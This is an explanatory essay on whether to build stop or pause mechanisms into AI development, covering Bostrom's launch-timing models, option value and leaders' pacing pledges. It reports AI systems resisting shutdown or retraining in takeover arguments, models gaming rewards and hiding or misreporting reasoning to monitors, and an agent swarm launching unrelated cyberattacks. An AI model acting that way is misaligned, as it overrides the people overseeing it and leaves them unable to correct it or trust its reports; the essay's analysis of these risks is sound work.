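# Whether to build a stop or pause mechanism into AI development, and what AI abundance depends on

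## What has to be decided about advanced AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as writing programs, reading medical scans or proving theorems. Several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States, want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI about as capable as humans across nearly all such tasks. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than humans at nearly all of them. It might make people far richer and let them live far longer, but it might also cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects.

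Societies can let AI development continue, let it continue but keep a way to halt it ready, or halt it now. A stop mechanism is any arrangement made in advance that lets someone halt the training or deployment of AI systems. A pause is a halt meant to end on a set date or when some condition is met. A ban has no end date, and its supporters would lift it only under stated conditions.

Whether a stop mechanism should exist is a separate question from whether anyone should use it today. Somebody who sees little danger in today's models can still favour a stop mechanism, just as railways fit emergency brakes to trains they expect to arrive safely, because nobody can negotiate a treaty or set up an inspectorate in the week it is needed. But a mechanism has drawbacks even if it is never used. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports an exchange from November in which the AI safety researcher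 Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on training the most capable models. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak's objection is about what enforcement would require, so it would apply even if he and Hendrycks agreed about the danger.

A stop mechanism could sit at any of four levels:

- In the system itself, engineers can build a control that shuts down a running model or cuts it off from the computers and networks it uses.
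- A company can bind itself to hold back training or release when a model fails its safety tests.
- A state can pass a law that lets a regulator or a court order developers to halt.
- In an international agreement, governments can promise one another not to build certain systems, and the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, thinks that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence.

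At each level, someone has to have the authority to stop. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* describes experts trying to work out who would decide on an emergency stop and what it would involve.

### How capable AI is in December 2026

Mathematics gives a fair idea of how fast AI is advancing. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on 10 August, an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, he had worked with an unreleased research version of Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The people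 who maintain Lean and its library certified the proof as correct the next day in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to control them in internal tests. None of these models is yet a superintelligence. Some insiders expect a technical fix, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI responded that it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it may hold back "even when it costs us". Because the insiders are anonymous, the article is better evidence of what staff fear than of how the models behave. If the strongest models are never released, a stop mechanism that applies only to public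 release would not cover them.

### Four ideas for weighing gains against risks

Much of the argument relies on four ideas from economics and statistics. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), provides round figures to illustrate them. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed with superintelligence would raise that average to 1,400.

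The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that launching superintelligence had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone immediately and a 50 per cent chance of giving each person 1,400 more years of life. The expected value would be 700 more years per person, compared with 40 without the launch. But the only possible results of launching are 1,400 years for everyone or immediate death for everyone, and philosophers disagree about whether the average is the right way to judge such a gamble.

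The figure of 1,400 years comes from a hazard rate, the chance of dying in a given year after surviving until then. In rich countries, about 0.07 per cent of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. If medicine could keep everyone at that rate permanently, the average remaining life would be 1 divided by 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Catastrophes can also have a hazard rate, the chance that one strikes in a given year if none has struck before.

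A discount rate gives a benefit less weight the longer one has to wait for it. At 3 per cent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year of life today. At that rate, 1,400 years of life count for as much as about 33 present years, and 40 years for as much as about 23, so a thirty-five-fold advantage shrinks to less than one and a half times. Bostrom uses the discount rate only to reflect that people may care less about later years, because the hazard rate in his model already accounts for the chance of dying before then.

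Diminishing marginal utility means that each further unit of income or life adds less wellbeing than the last. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to income raised to the power of −γ, so a larger γ means a faster decline. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to someone earning $100,000 a year as to someone earning $10,000. If γ is 2, it is worth a hundredth as much. A high γ therefore weakens the case for risking lives for higher incomes, at least for people who are already comfortable.

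### Why superintelligence could kill everyone, or cure disease

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out how misalignment could end in extinction. People find it hard to say exactly what they want, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Whatever its goal, a system can usually pursue it better if it keeps running, gathers resources and prevents anyone from changing the goal. AI might also become good enough at AI research to improve itself, and soon surpass human abilities. If its developers then noticed that its goal was wrong and tried to switch it off or retrain it, the system would have a reason to resist. If it could also plan and persuade much better than they could,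 it would probably succeed.

An AI system could kill people without hating them. *Extinction of the human species* gives the example of an AI that alters the Earth's environment on a large scale and is indifferent to whether humans survive. Swoboda and colleagues also describe a separate risk, that people could use AI, even without superintelligence, to make weapons such as new pathogens.

The argument that AI could take over concerns systems that nobody has built, but existing models now provide some support for two of its steps. Researchers told Mills that models which learn by trial and error get better at cheating to collect rewards as they become more capable, and that the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning from their monitors or given a false account of it. This evidence is far from showing that a system could defeat every human attempt to stop it.

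Critics reply that people would have many chances to intervene. In one version of this argument, which Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct from an article by Blake Richards and others, a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips. It would therefore have reason to keep them alive until machines ran the whole economy, and people could decide never to let that happen. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that such checkpoints would hold once a superintelligence existed, because it could earn money on financial markets and persuade or trick people into helping it. Earlier checkpoints look more promising, beginning with the decision whether to build a superintelligence. If Swoboda and colleagues are right, an off switch inside a finished superintelligence is the least dependable kind of stop mechanism, and the other three levels matter more.

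The hopes rest on the same abilities. About 170,000 people die every day from all causes, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could enormously speed up medicine. His examples include regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys and reversing ageing. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) cites smaller advances that AI has already made possible. One is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, the molecules to which most drugs bind. Others are halicin (2020) and abaucin (2023), two antibiotics that researchers found with the help of AI. These cases show that AI can shorten the search for a drug. A cure for ageing would be a far larger step, and it would still have to work in patients.

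Incomes could rise if AI does most mental work cheaply, because the same number of people could then produce many more goods and services. A future in which AI makes goods and services, including health care, plentiful is usually called abundance. Most people would not necessarily get a share, since a country's output can grow while wages do not.

### The three positions

Some people think AI development should continue without a halt because the gains are so large and so many people would die with each year of delay. Others would let development continue but keep a working way to stop it when tests show that a system is unsafe. A third group wants to stop now and thinks nobody should build superintelligence until someone has shown that it is safe.

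Bostrom argues that even high risks are often worth accepting, but under many of the assumptions he considers, he recommends moving fast to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* he discusses, want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

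People disagree partly about the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts it at about 50 per cent, while others put it far lower or higher. People also disagree about which mistake would be worse. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the harm from too much regulation would be tiny compared with the harm from too little. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people would hardly forget a technology with so much to offer. Someone who fears a permanent halt will reject that second claim and see stopping as much more harmful.

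### Whether the question is a distraction

Some critics think this is the wrong debate. Jecker and colleagues, who write as bioethicists, argue that headlines about extinction draw attention from the harms AI does now. They cite a preliminary study in which the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender. Their other concerns include misinformation, the loss of privacy, and the unfair spread of AI's benefits between rich and poor countries. They also see a conflict of interest when the people who warn about AI, and offer to guide its ethics, run the companies that profit from it. Finally, they argue that it would be inconsistent to halt AI over the risk of extinction while doing little about nuclear weapons or climate change. That argument has some force, but it could equally be a reason to do more about nuclear weapons.

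Müller and Spielkamp wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making. They say they take long-term risks seriously but see three faults in the debate over whether AI will bring salvation or extinction. First, it treats superintelligence as inevitable. Second, it makes guesses look precise, although a survey of experts about an unprecedented event collects opinions and cannot measure how often the event happens. Third, it looks neutral because everybody opposes extinction, but it allows huge hypothetical numbers to outweigh rights and dignity. They would rather assess AI's effects on fundamental rights, investigate harms in particular places, and give the people affected a say.

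Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns about AI. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants thought more likely than a catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance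 after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the third experiment.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying about extinction leaves less for other problems. It is weaker evidence about institutions, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, notes that funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open questions. Müller and Spielkamp are mainly concerned with these, and report that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Swoboda and colleagues offer a partial answer on lawmaking. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. This is only one state, but the outcome is the opposite of what the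 distraction theory predicts.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Jecker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, proposing a "wide-angle lens" that takes extinction seriously alongside other ethical concerns. Müller and Spielkamp are less hopeful, and think the two outlooks will stay at odds as long as one of them multiplies small probabilities by endless future generations. But concern about extinction does not depend on that multiplication, because everyone now alive would die too. Someone who puts rights first can also object to a company exposing people to such a danger without asking them.

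Their complaint about inevitability even supports asking whether to build a stop mechanism. They want superintelligence treated as "one policy outcome that may be promoted or avoided like others", and a society can't do that if it has no means of stopping. Some of the same regulatory powers would serve both causes, since a regulator who can inspect a model and order its withdrawal can act against a biased diagnostic tool as well as a system that evades control. The two causes would still compete for some money and staff because, as Swoboda and colleagues concede, cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

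## The case for continuing without a pause

People who want AI development to continue without a pause first point out that about 170,000 people already die each day, or 62 million a year, most of them from ageing and disease. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that without it everyone will die anyway, most people now alive within a few decades and the gravely ill much sooner.

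Bostrom compares developing AI to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which opponents of AI development sometimes use, because a roulette player who puts the gun down is safe. A patient who declines the surgery can expect to live several more months, with a risk of death that is small on any one day but adds up. The operation might kill the patient, but if it succeeds it brings many more years in better health. A sensible patient would ask how large each risk is, how much the extra years are worth, and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available.

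Neither choice is safe, as in the comparison with surgery. But a patient with months to live has little to lose, whereas people alive today have about 40 years left on average. A surgeon would hesitate to offer a very dangerous operation to someone with that long to live. Bostrom's case therefore depends on how much a successful launch would add to people's lives.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model has only two options: launch superintelligence immediately, or never launch it. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. A successful launch brings 1,400 years and a failed one none, so launching gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400. That is higher than the 40 years they have without it as long as

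x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the probability of catastrophe is below about 97 per cent. Even with a 90 per cent chance that everyone dies, people could expect 140 more years on average, over three times what they have now.

If superintelligence left ageing uncured and added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. Irving's estimate of about 50 per cent would then rule out a launch. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", which would be low enough to launch. The comparison is rough, because Hinton was responding to a claim about the next decade and added that nobody really knows how to estimate the risk.

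Bostrom also gives a general condition, which allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length:

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁)/(q₁ · m₀)

- m₀ is the hazard rate without superintelligence. An average of 40 more years corresponds to 1/40, or 2.5 per cent.
- m₁ is the hazard rate after a successful launch, about 0.07 per cent if people then have 1,400 years.
- q₀ is the quality of a year of life before the launch.
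- q₁ is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

If the two qualities are equal, they cancel out and the limit is 97 per cent again. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit for a gain of 20 years would rise from 33 to 67 per cent. The formula also shows why delay might be worse for the poor. A destitute person might find life after a launch four times as good, which would raise their limit for the same gain to 83 per cent, provided that the abundance reached them.

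Bostrom thinks his figures are cautious in some respects, because superintelligence could also prevent deaths from infections, accidents and suicide, and a misaligned one might not kill everybody. But the simple model has no discount rate. A rate of 3 per cent would greatly narrow the gap between 40 years and 1,400, and so lower the limit from 97 per cent to about 30 per cent.

Bostrom's model provides the best quantitative argument for continuing without a pause, but he doesn't hold that position himself. He writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy recommendation, because nobody controls when superintelligence arrives and any attempt to change the date would have other effects. His own rough advice includes a brief pause before full deployment.

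In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's decision to leave future generations for later work a "deniability clause", and holds him responsible for what he chose to publish first. His complaint has some merit, since a limit of 97 per cent is much easier to quote than the qualifications around it.

### Other reasons not to wait

Superintelligence might protect people from other catastrophes. Bostrom suggests that it could help governments avoid wars, foresee the results of large decisions and counter new biological weapons. A pause would also give people longer to misuse existing AI before better systems are available to defend against that misuse.

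Protection against other catastrophes raises the model's limit only a little. Suppose that war, pandemics and similar dangers had a one-in-500 chance of killing everyone each year, and that superintelligence would remove that risk. The limit would rise from 97.1 to 97.4 per cent, or from 33 to 38 per cent if AI added just 20 years of life. Ordinary deaths are so common that a rare catastrophe makes little difference to anyone's own life expectancy. Such protection is a much stronger reason to continue for people who also count future generations.

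Some supporters of fast AI development think that a government that halted AI would be harming the sick, not merely failing to help them. They compare a law that blocks medical progress to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating and is to blame when the patient dies. Their opponents reply that the disease kills the patient, and that nobody has a right to discoveries that scientists have not yet made. The gunman comparison works best for a law against a treatment that already exists. A halt to superintelligence would block something that might lead to a treatment but might also kill the patient.

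In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nicholas Decker goes further than Bostrom. He accepts that AI could cause extinction and thinks some safety work is worthwhile, but if he had to choose between stopping AI and running a substantial risk of extinction, he would run the risk. Since everyone will die anyway, he regards extinction as a change in when people die. He also thinks being dead does not harm people, because the dead experience nothing. Some people object that it is wrong to expose others to a risk of death. Decker replies that everyone already does this, for example by driving to work or talking to someone while carrying the flu. He also believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality.

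Decker's view of death weakens his own conclusion. If it hardly matters when people die, it hardly matters whether AI lets them live a thousand years longer. But if longer lives are worth having, a catastrophe that takes an average of 40 years from everyone alive is an enormous loss, even though they would all have died eventually. A reader similarly commented on the essay that reshuffling deaths is "a really big deal" for someone who counts only people now alive. Driving does show that people accept some risks to others, but those risks are tiny compared with the ones Decker is willing to run.

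Other opponents of a slowdown have quite different expectations. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, on the blog thezvi, discusses critics of an open letter that called for slower AI development. These critics want AI to go fast. The post disagrees with them and notes that the progress they imagine is "not all that fast", even if it is very fast by historical standards. Someone who expects AI to be a powerful but fairly ordinary technology can reasonably see little need for a pause. But that person can't also use Bostrom's figures, because an AI too weak to threaten humanity may well be too weak to cure ageing.

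### Rivals, and what the companies' leaders now say

Even people who would prefer to wait may think that waiting is impossible. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thought that powerful AI emerges so readily from enough data and computing power that if one company did not build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democratic countries stopped, he thought authoritarian governments would continue, and he saw no way to make them stop. He feared that they could then subjugate the democracies.

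Amodei thought democratic countries could gain some time by denying chips and chip-making equipment to authoritarian ones for a few years, then using their lead to build AI more carefully. But American policymakers had largely rejected even this, which he attributed to the trillions of dollars at stake.

The argument from rivals is about feasibility. If one company's halt only changes who builds superintelligence first, it may save nobody. But everyone might still be better off if all the rivals stopped together, so the argument fails once somebody finds a way to enforce a joint halt. Amodei's essay also relies on his relative optimism about misalignment. He wrote that people who do not build AI systems every day put too much trust in neat theories of how AI would behave. Häggström replies that if Amodei's laboratory experience has given him reasons to doubt the predictions of disaster, he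 should spell them out.

By September, Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

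He still did not want a halt. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states as far as possible. He also still believed that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his own father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

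Other leaders quickly agreed. Day (2026) reports in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* that Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators, and that Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". According to Samrat X and Sharma, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the essay. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) adds that Altman expected the greater focus on safety to have a downside but thought it worthwhile. President Trump disagreed, saying that slowing down would give China an advantage. Grech (2026) found in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended a slowdown in the days after Trump's attack.

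On 30 November, Amodei and Altman each explained their plans. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. It has also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, but they also proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman thinks these limits could rise as safety measures improve.

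The heads of these companies no longer argue for going as fast as possible, but they still want to build more capable AI. Samrat X and Sharma suspect the executives' warnings may be partly self-serving, though they think the danger could still be real. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of a change of mind than any essay, but it is short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when the only safe option is to stop the car.

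### What the launch-now-or-never model leaves out

The most obvious omission is the option of launching later. Suppose that a launch today had a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that a year of safety work would reduce this to 50 per cent. Launching today would give people an average of 140 more years, compared with 40 if there were no launch. Waiting a year would give them about 680, allowing for the 2.5 per cent who would die in the meantime. A risk can therefore be below the 97 per cent limit and still be foolish to take now. Bostrom accepts this and devotes most of his paper to when to launch.

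The high limit also depends on radical life extension, which nobody has achieved. Suppose a successful launch had a one-in-ten chance of leading to lives of 1,400 years, and otherwise left lifespans as they are. People would then live another 176 years on average after a success, and the limit would be 77 per cent. If the chance were one in a hundred, the average would be about 54 years and the limit 25 per cent. Under the model, launching can therefore still be the better choice even if radical life extension is unlikely. But at the lower limit, everyone would be accepting a one-in-four risk of immediate death for a less than 1 per cent chance of a very long life.

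Superintelligence may not be the only route to longer lives. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that medicine will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, without AGI. Most people alive today could then expect to survive a delay of 50 years, and it might make sense to spend that time on safety. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away, but he does not estimate how likely it is. Someone with high hopes for ordinary medicine, or for specialised AI that designs drugs, has much less reason to hurry.

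Even if the gains were certain, people might not want to maximise their life expectancy. Häggström imagines asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He doubts that the answer would be 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent, and expects most people to find the question absurd. Defenders of the model could say that people are confused about what they really want. Häggström does not reject all paternalism, but he objects to giving people longer lives if it means a 95 per cent chance that everyone dies. He adds that many people, himself included, care about what happens to humanity after their own deaths, and the model does not account for this.

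Bostrom partly concedes this. He thinks few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, and that they might still refuse if winning added an extra year. The extra year means the flip would raise their life expectancy, so anyone who refuses it is not trying to maximise life expectancy. His later models therefore apply diminishing marginal utility to years of life. This makes an early launch less attractive, but the models can still favour one despite large risks.

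Häggström's prediction about the average person and Decker's belief that everyone would accept the trade are both guesses. Bostrom cites one study of what people choose, which asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. Bostrom takes this as evidence that old people highly value staying alive, which supports his view that extra years would be worth having. But the patients were also reluctant to give up time they expected to have in exchange for a better life, and a launch would put all of that time at risk.

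## The case for building in a pause and using it when tests call for it

Nobody has to decide today whether to launch a superintelligence, because none exists. Developers could build one, test it, and then launch it or hold it back depending on the results. That plan works only if somebody can hold the system back, so even someone who expects every test to go well may want a pause to be available.

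An example with invented numbers shows what such a pause could be worth. Suppose a finished system is equally likely to be fairly safe, with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, or dangerous, with a 40 per cent chance. A successful launch is worth 100 and a disaster 0. Holding the system back for repairs is worth 80, because people would probably get the benefits eventually but some would die waiting.

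- If developers always launch, the average chance of disaster is 20.5 per cent and the expected value is 79.5.
- If they always hold back, they get 80.
- If they first run a test that reliably shows which kind of system they have, they launch the safe one, with an expected value of 99, and hold back the dangerous one, for 80. The average is 89.5.

Always launching and always holding back are almost equally good here, and testing first beats both by about ten points. Even if the test were wrong a fifth of the time for both kinds of system, the expected value would still be 85.6. But it would fall back to 79.5 if dangerous systems always passed, or if the test worked perfectly but nobody could act on the result. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) accordingly treats the ability to restrain AI development as a separate requirement, alongside progress in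 safety and the ability to evaluate risk.

The option to pause is worth nothing to someone who would never use it. Launching the dangerous system has an expected value of 60, so if holding back were worth only 50, it would be better to launch even after a failed test. Some gravely ill people may be in that position, since they could die before the repairs are finished.

### If the pause became permanent

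The example assumes that a pause ends when the repairs are done. Suppose instead that creating the mechanism has a probability q of leading to a permanent stop, even for safe systems, perhaps because regulators never again approve a launch. Let a permanent stop be worth 20. The expected value of testing first is then

(1 − q) × 89.5 + q × 20 = 89.5 − 69.5q

Once q passes about 14 per cent, this is lower than the 79.5 from always launching. If the mechanism can harden only after a system has failed its test, the limit rises to one in three, because safe systems would still be launched. This is a good reason to make a failed test the only trigger for a pause.

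The limit on q also depends on how bad a permanent stop would be. Someone fairly content with the world as it is might value a permanent stop at 60, and would then accept a q of up to 34 per cent even for the mechanism that can block safe systems.

Nobody has measured q, and guesses differ greatly. Grace thinks it is low, and compares opponents of a halt to a person on fire who refuses to be put out for fear of never getting warm again. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period of little investment and slow progress. In wolajacy's account, AI advances because computing gets cheaper and investors keep spending more, and their spending depends on momentum that would be hard to restore.

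This is a reasonable worry about a halt to all training, which would remove the prospect that investors are paying for. It applies less to delaying the release of one finished system by some months. Cheaper computing would also keep making AI easier to build during a winter, so a collapse in investment might cause a long delay rather than a permanent stop.

### What economists say about irreversible choices

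In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar problem in environmental policy. A government that leaves a wild area alone can still develop it later, but it cannot easily restore the area after developing it. Arrow and Fisher showed that when people expect to learn more about the area's value, comparing the average benefits of the two choices makes development look too attractive, because the comparison leaves out the chance to use what people learn. Economists call the value of that chance "option value", and it accounts for the ten points in the example.

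Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply this reasoning to new technology in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a technology makes many industries more productive but might turn out to be disastrous, and industries that have adopted it may be unable to switch back. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually and speed up as evidence of its safety accumulates. If the possible damage grows with the technology's power, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies left to themselves adopt it too fast because other people bear part of the damage.

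Their result supports caution in spreading AI through the economy, where one industry can learn from another's experience. It is less useful if the first launch of a superintelligence could kill everyone, because nobody could then learn from the mistake. Option value can also count against a pause, because a ban that nobody could lift would be irreversible, and so are the deaths of people who might have been cured. Arrow and Fisher's argument favours a pause only if a pause is easier to undo than a launch.

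### How long it is worth waiting

Bostrom estimates the best delay by extending his launch-now-or-never model, the one in which any risk below 97 per cent was acceptable. Like that model, the new one counts only people alive today. Let p₀ be the probability of catastrophe if the launch happened now. Safety work reduces it at a rate r, so after t years it is

p₀ · e^(−rt)

If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. As before, the yearly death rates m₀ and m₁, without superintelligence and after a successful launch, are 2.5 and about 0.07 per cent. Someone alive today can then expect to live for

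E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years. The first part is the years before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that a success brings.

To find the best date, suppose the risk has fallen to p and consider postponing the launch slightly. Per year of delay, the effects on a person's expected years are:

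- a gain of 1, the time lived during the delay
- a gain of rp/m₁, because the launch is now safer
- a loss of m₀(1 − p)/m₁, because the person may die before the launch

Waiting stops being worthwhile when the loss equals the two gains together. Multiplying everything by m₁ gives m₀(1 − p) = m₁ + rp, and therefore

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

So the rule is to launch once the risk has fallen to this threshold. The time it takes to get there is Bostrom's optimal delay:

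t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the risk starts below the threshold, it is best to launch at once. With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the threshold is about 19 per cent. A starting risk of 20 per cent then calls for about eight months' delay, and one of 50 per cent for about nine years. Other rates of progress give quite different answers:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 80% |
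|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Starting from a 50 per cent risk, the longest delays in this model come with safety progress of around 10 per cent a year. The wait is soon over if progress is very fast, and there is often no point in waiting if it is very slow, as in the first row. Launching can then be the better choice even at a risk above 50 per cent, because everybody alive would otherwise die before the risk fell much.

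### Whether 2.5 per cent of people die each year

The death rate of 2.5 per cent is much too high for the next few years. It gives the average of 40 more years of life, but it also implies over 200 million deaths a year. About 62 million people actually die each year, or about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Most people alive today are young and will probably die several decades from now, but the model applies the same risk of death every year.

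Bostrom does not run his model with the actual death rate. Putting that rate into his formula, with safety progress of 10 per cent a year, gives a threshold of (0.0075 − 0.0007)/(0.0075 + 0.105), or about 6 per cent instead of 19. The substitution is fair for a near-term decision because the gains and losses from a short delay depend on how many people die during that delay rather than in 2060.

A starting risk of 20 per cent would then justify waiting up to 11 years instead of eight months, and a risk of 50 per cent up to 20 years instead of nine years. The best delays would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, which gradually raises the threshold. Still, the corrected model supports a long wait at many of the risk levels people fear, whereas the original seemed to support haste.

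Deaths could rise during a pause. Bostrom worries that AI systems just short of AGI might help people make biological weapons, flood battlefields with autonomous drones or set off a major war. If such dangers added one percentage point to the yearly death rate, the threshold would rise from 6 to about 14 per cent. But an increase that large would mean more than 80 million extra deaths a year, so only a very dangerous pause would restore anything like the original result.

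### Impatience, better lives and aversion to risk

Bostrom then adds considerations that the simple model omits. The figures below use his formulas, again with 10 per cent yearly safety progress and his 2.5 per cent death rate.

Discounting future years at 3 per cent lowers the threshold from 19 to 15 per cent and, when the risk starts at 50 per cent, lengthens the best delay from nine years to 11.

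If life after a success is also twice as good as life today, the threshold rises to 25 per cent and the delay falls to about seven years. Impatience now has the opposite effect and favours an earlier launch, because a person who discounts the future wants the better life to start soon. The effect of quality has a ceiling, because a better life after the launch also gives people more reason to make sure the launch succeeds. Even if that life were infinitely good, the threshold would be 34 per cent, and a starting risk of 50 per cent would still justify waiting three and a half years.

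Bostrom models aversion to risk with diminishing marginal utility. His medium setting for γ, 0.26, comes from research in health economics. Applied directly to years of life, it makes 1,400 years about 14 times as valuable as 40, instead of 35 times. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and the model already includes discounting and better quality of life, adding this aversion lengthens the best delay from about seven years to more than eight. The research concerned lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether people's preferences follow the same curve over many centuries.

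The actual death rate matters less once discounting and a better quality of life are both in the model. Without aversion to risk, it lowers the threshold from 25 per cent to about 15. If nobody died while waiting, the threshold would still be 11 per cent. At these settings, then, most of the reason to hurry is impatience for a better life, and less of it comes from the 170,000 deaths a day that give the case for speed much of its moral force. Someone who thinks societies should not gamble with lives out of impatience can accept Bostrom's equations and still want to wait much longer than he does.

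### Pausing after the system has been built

So far, safety has improved at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it will improve fastest just after AGI becomes technically possible, when researchers can study the real system instead of guessing. They could run it in a closed environment, look for ways it fails and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the pace before AGI, and very slow progress after that.

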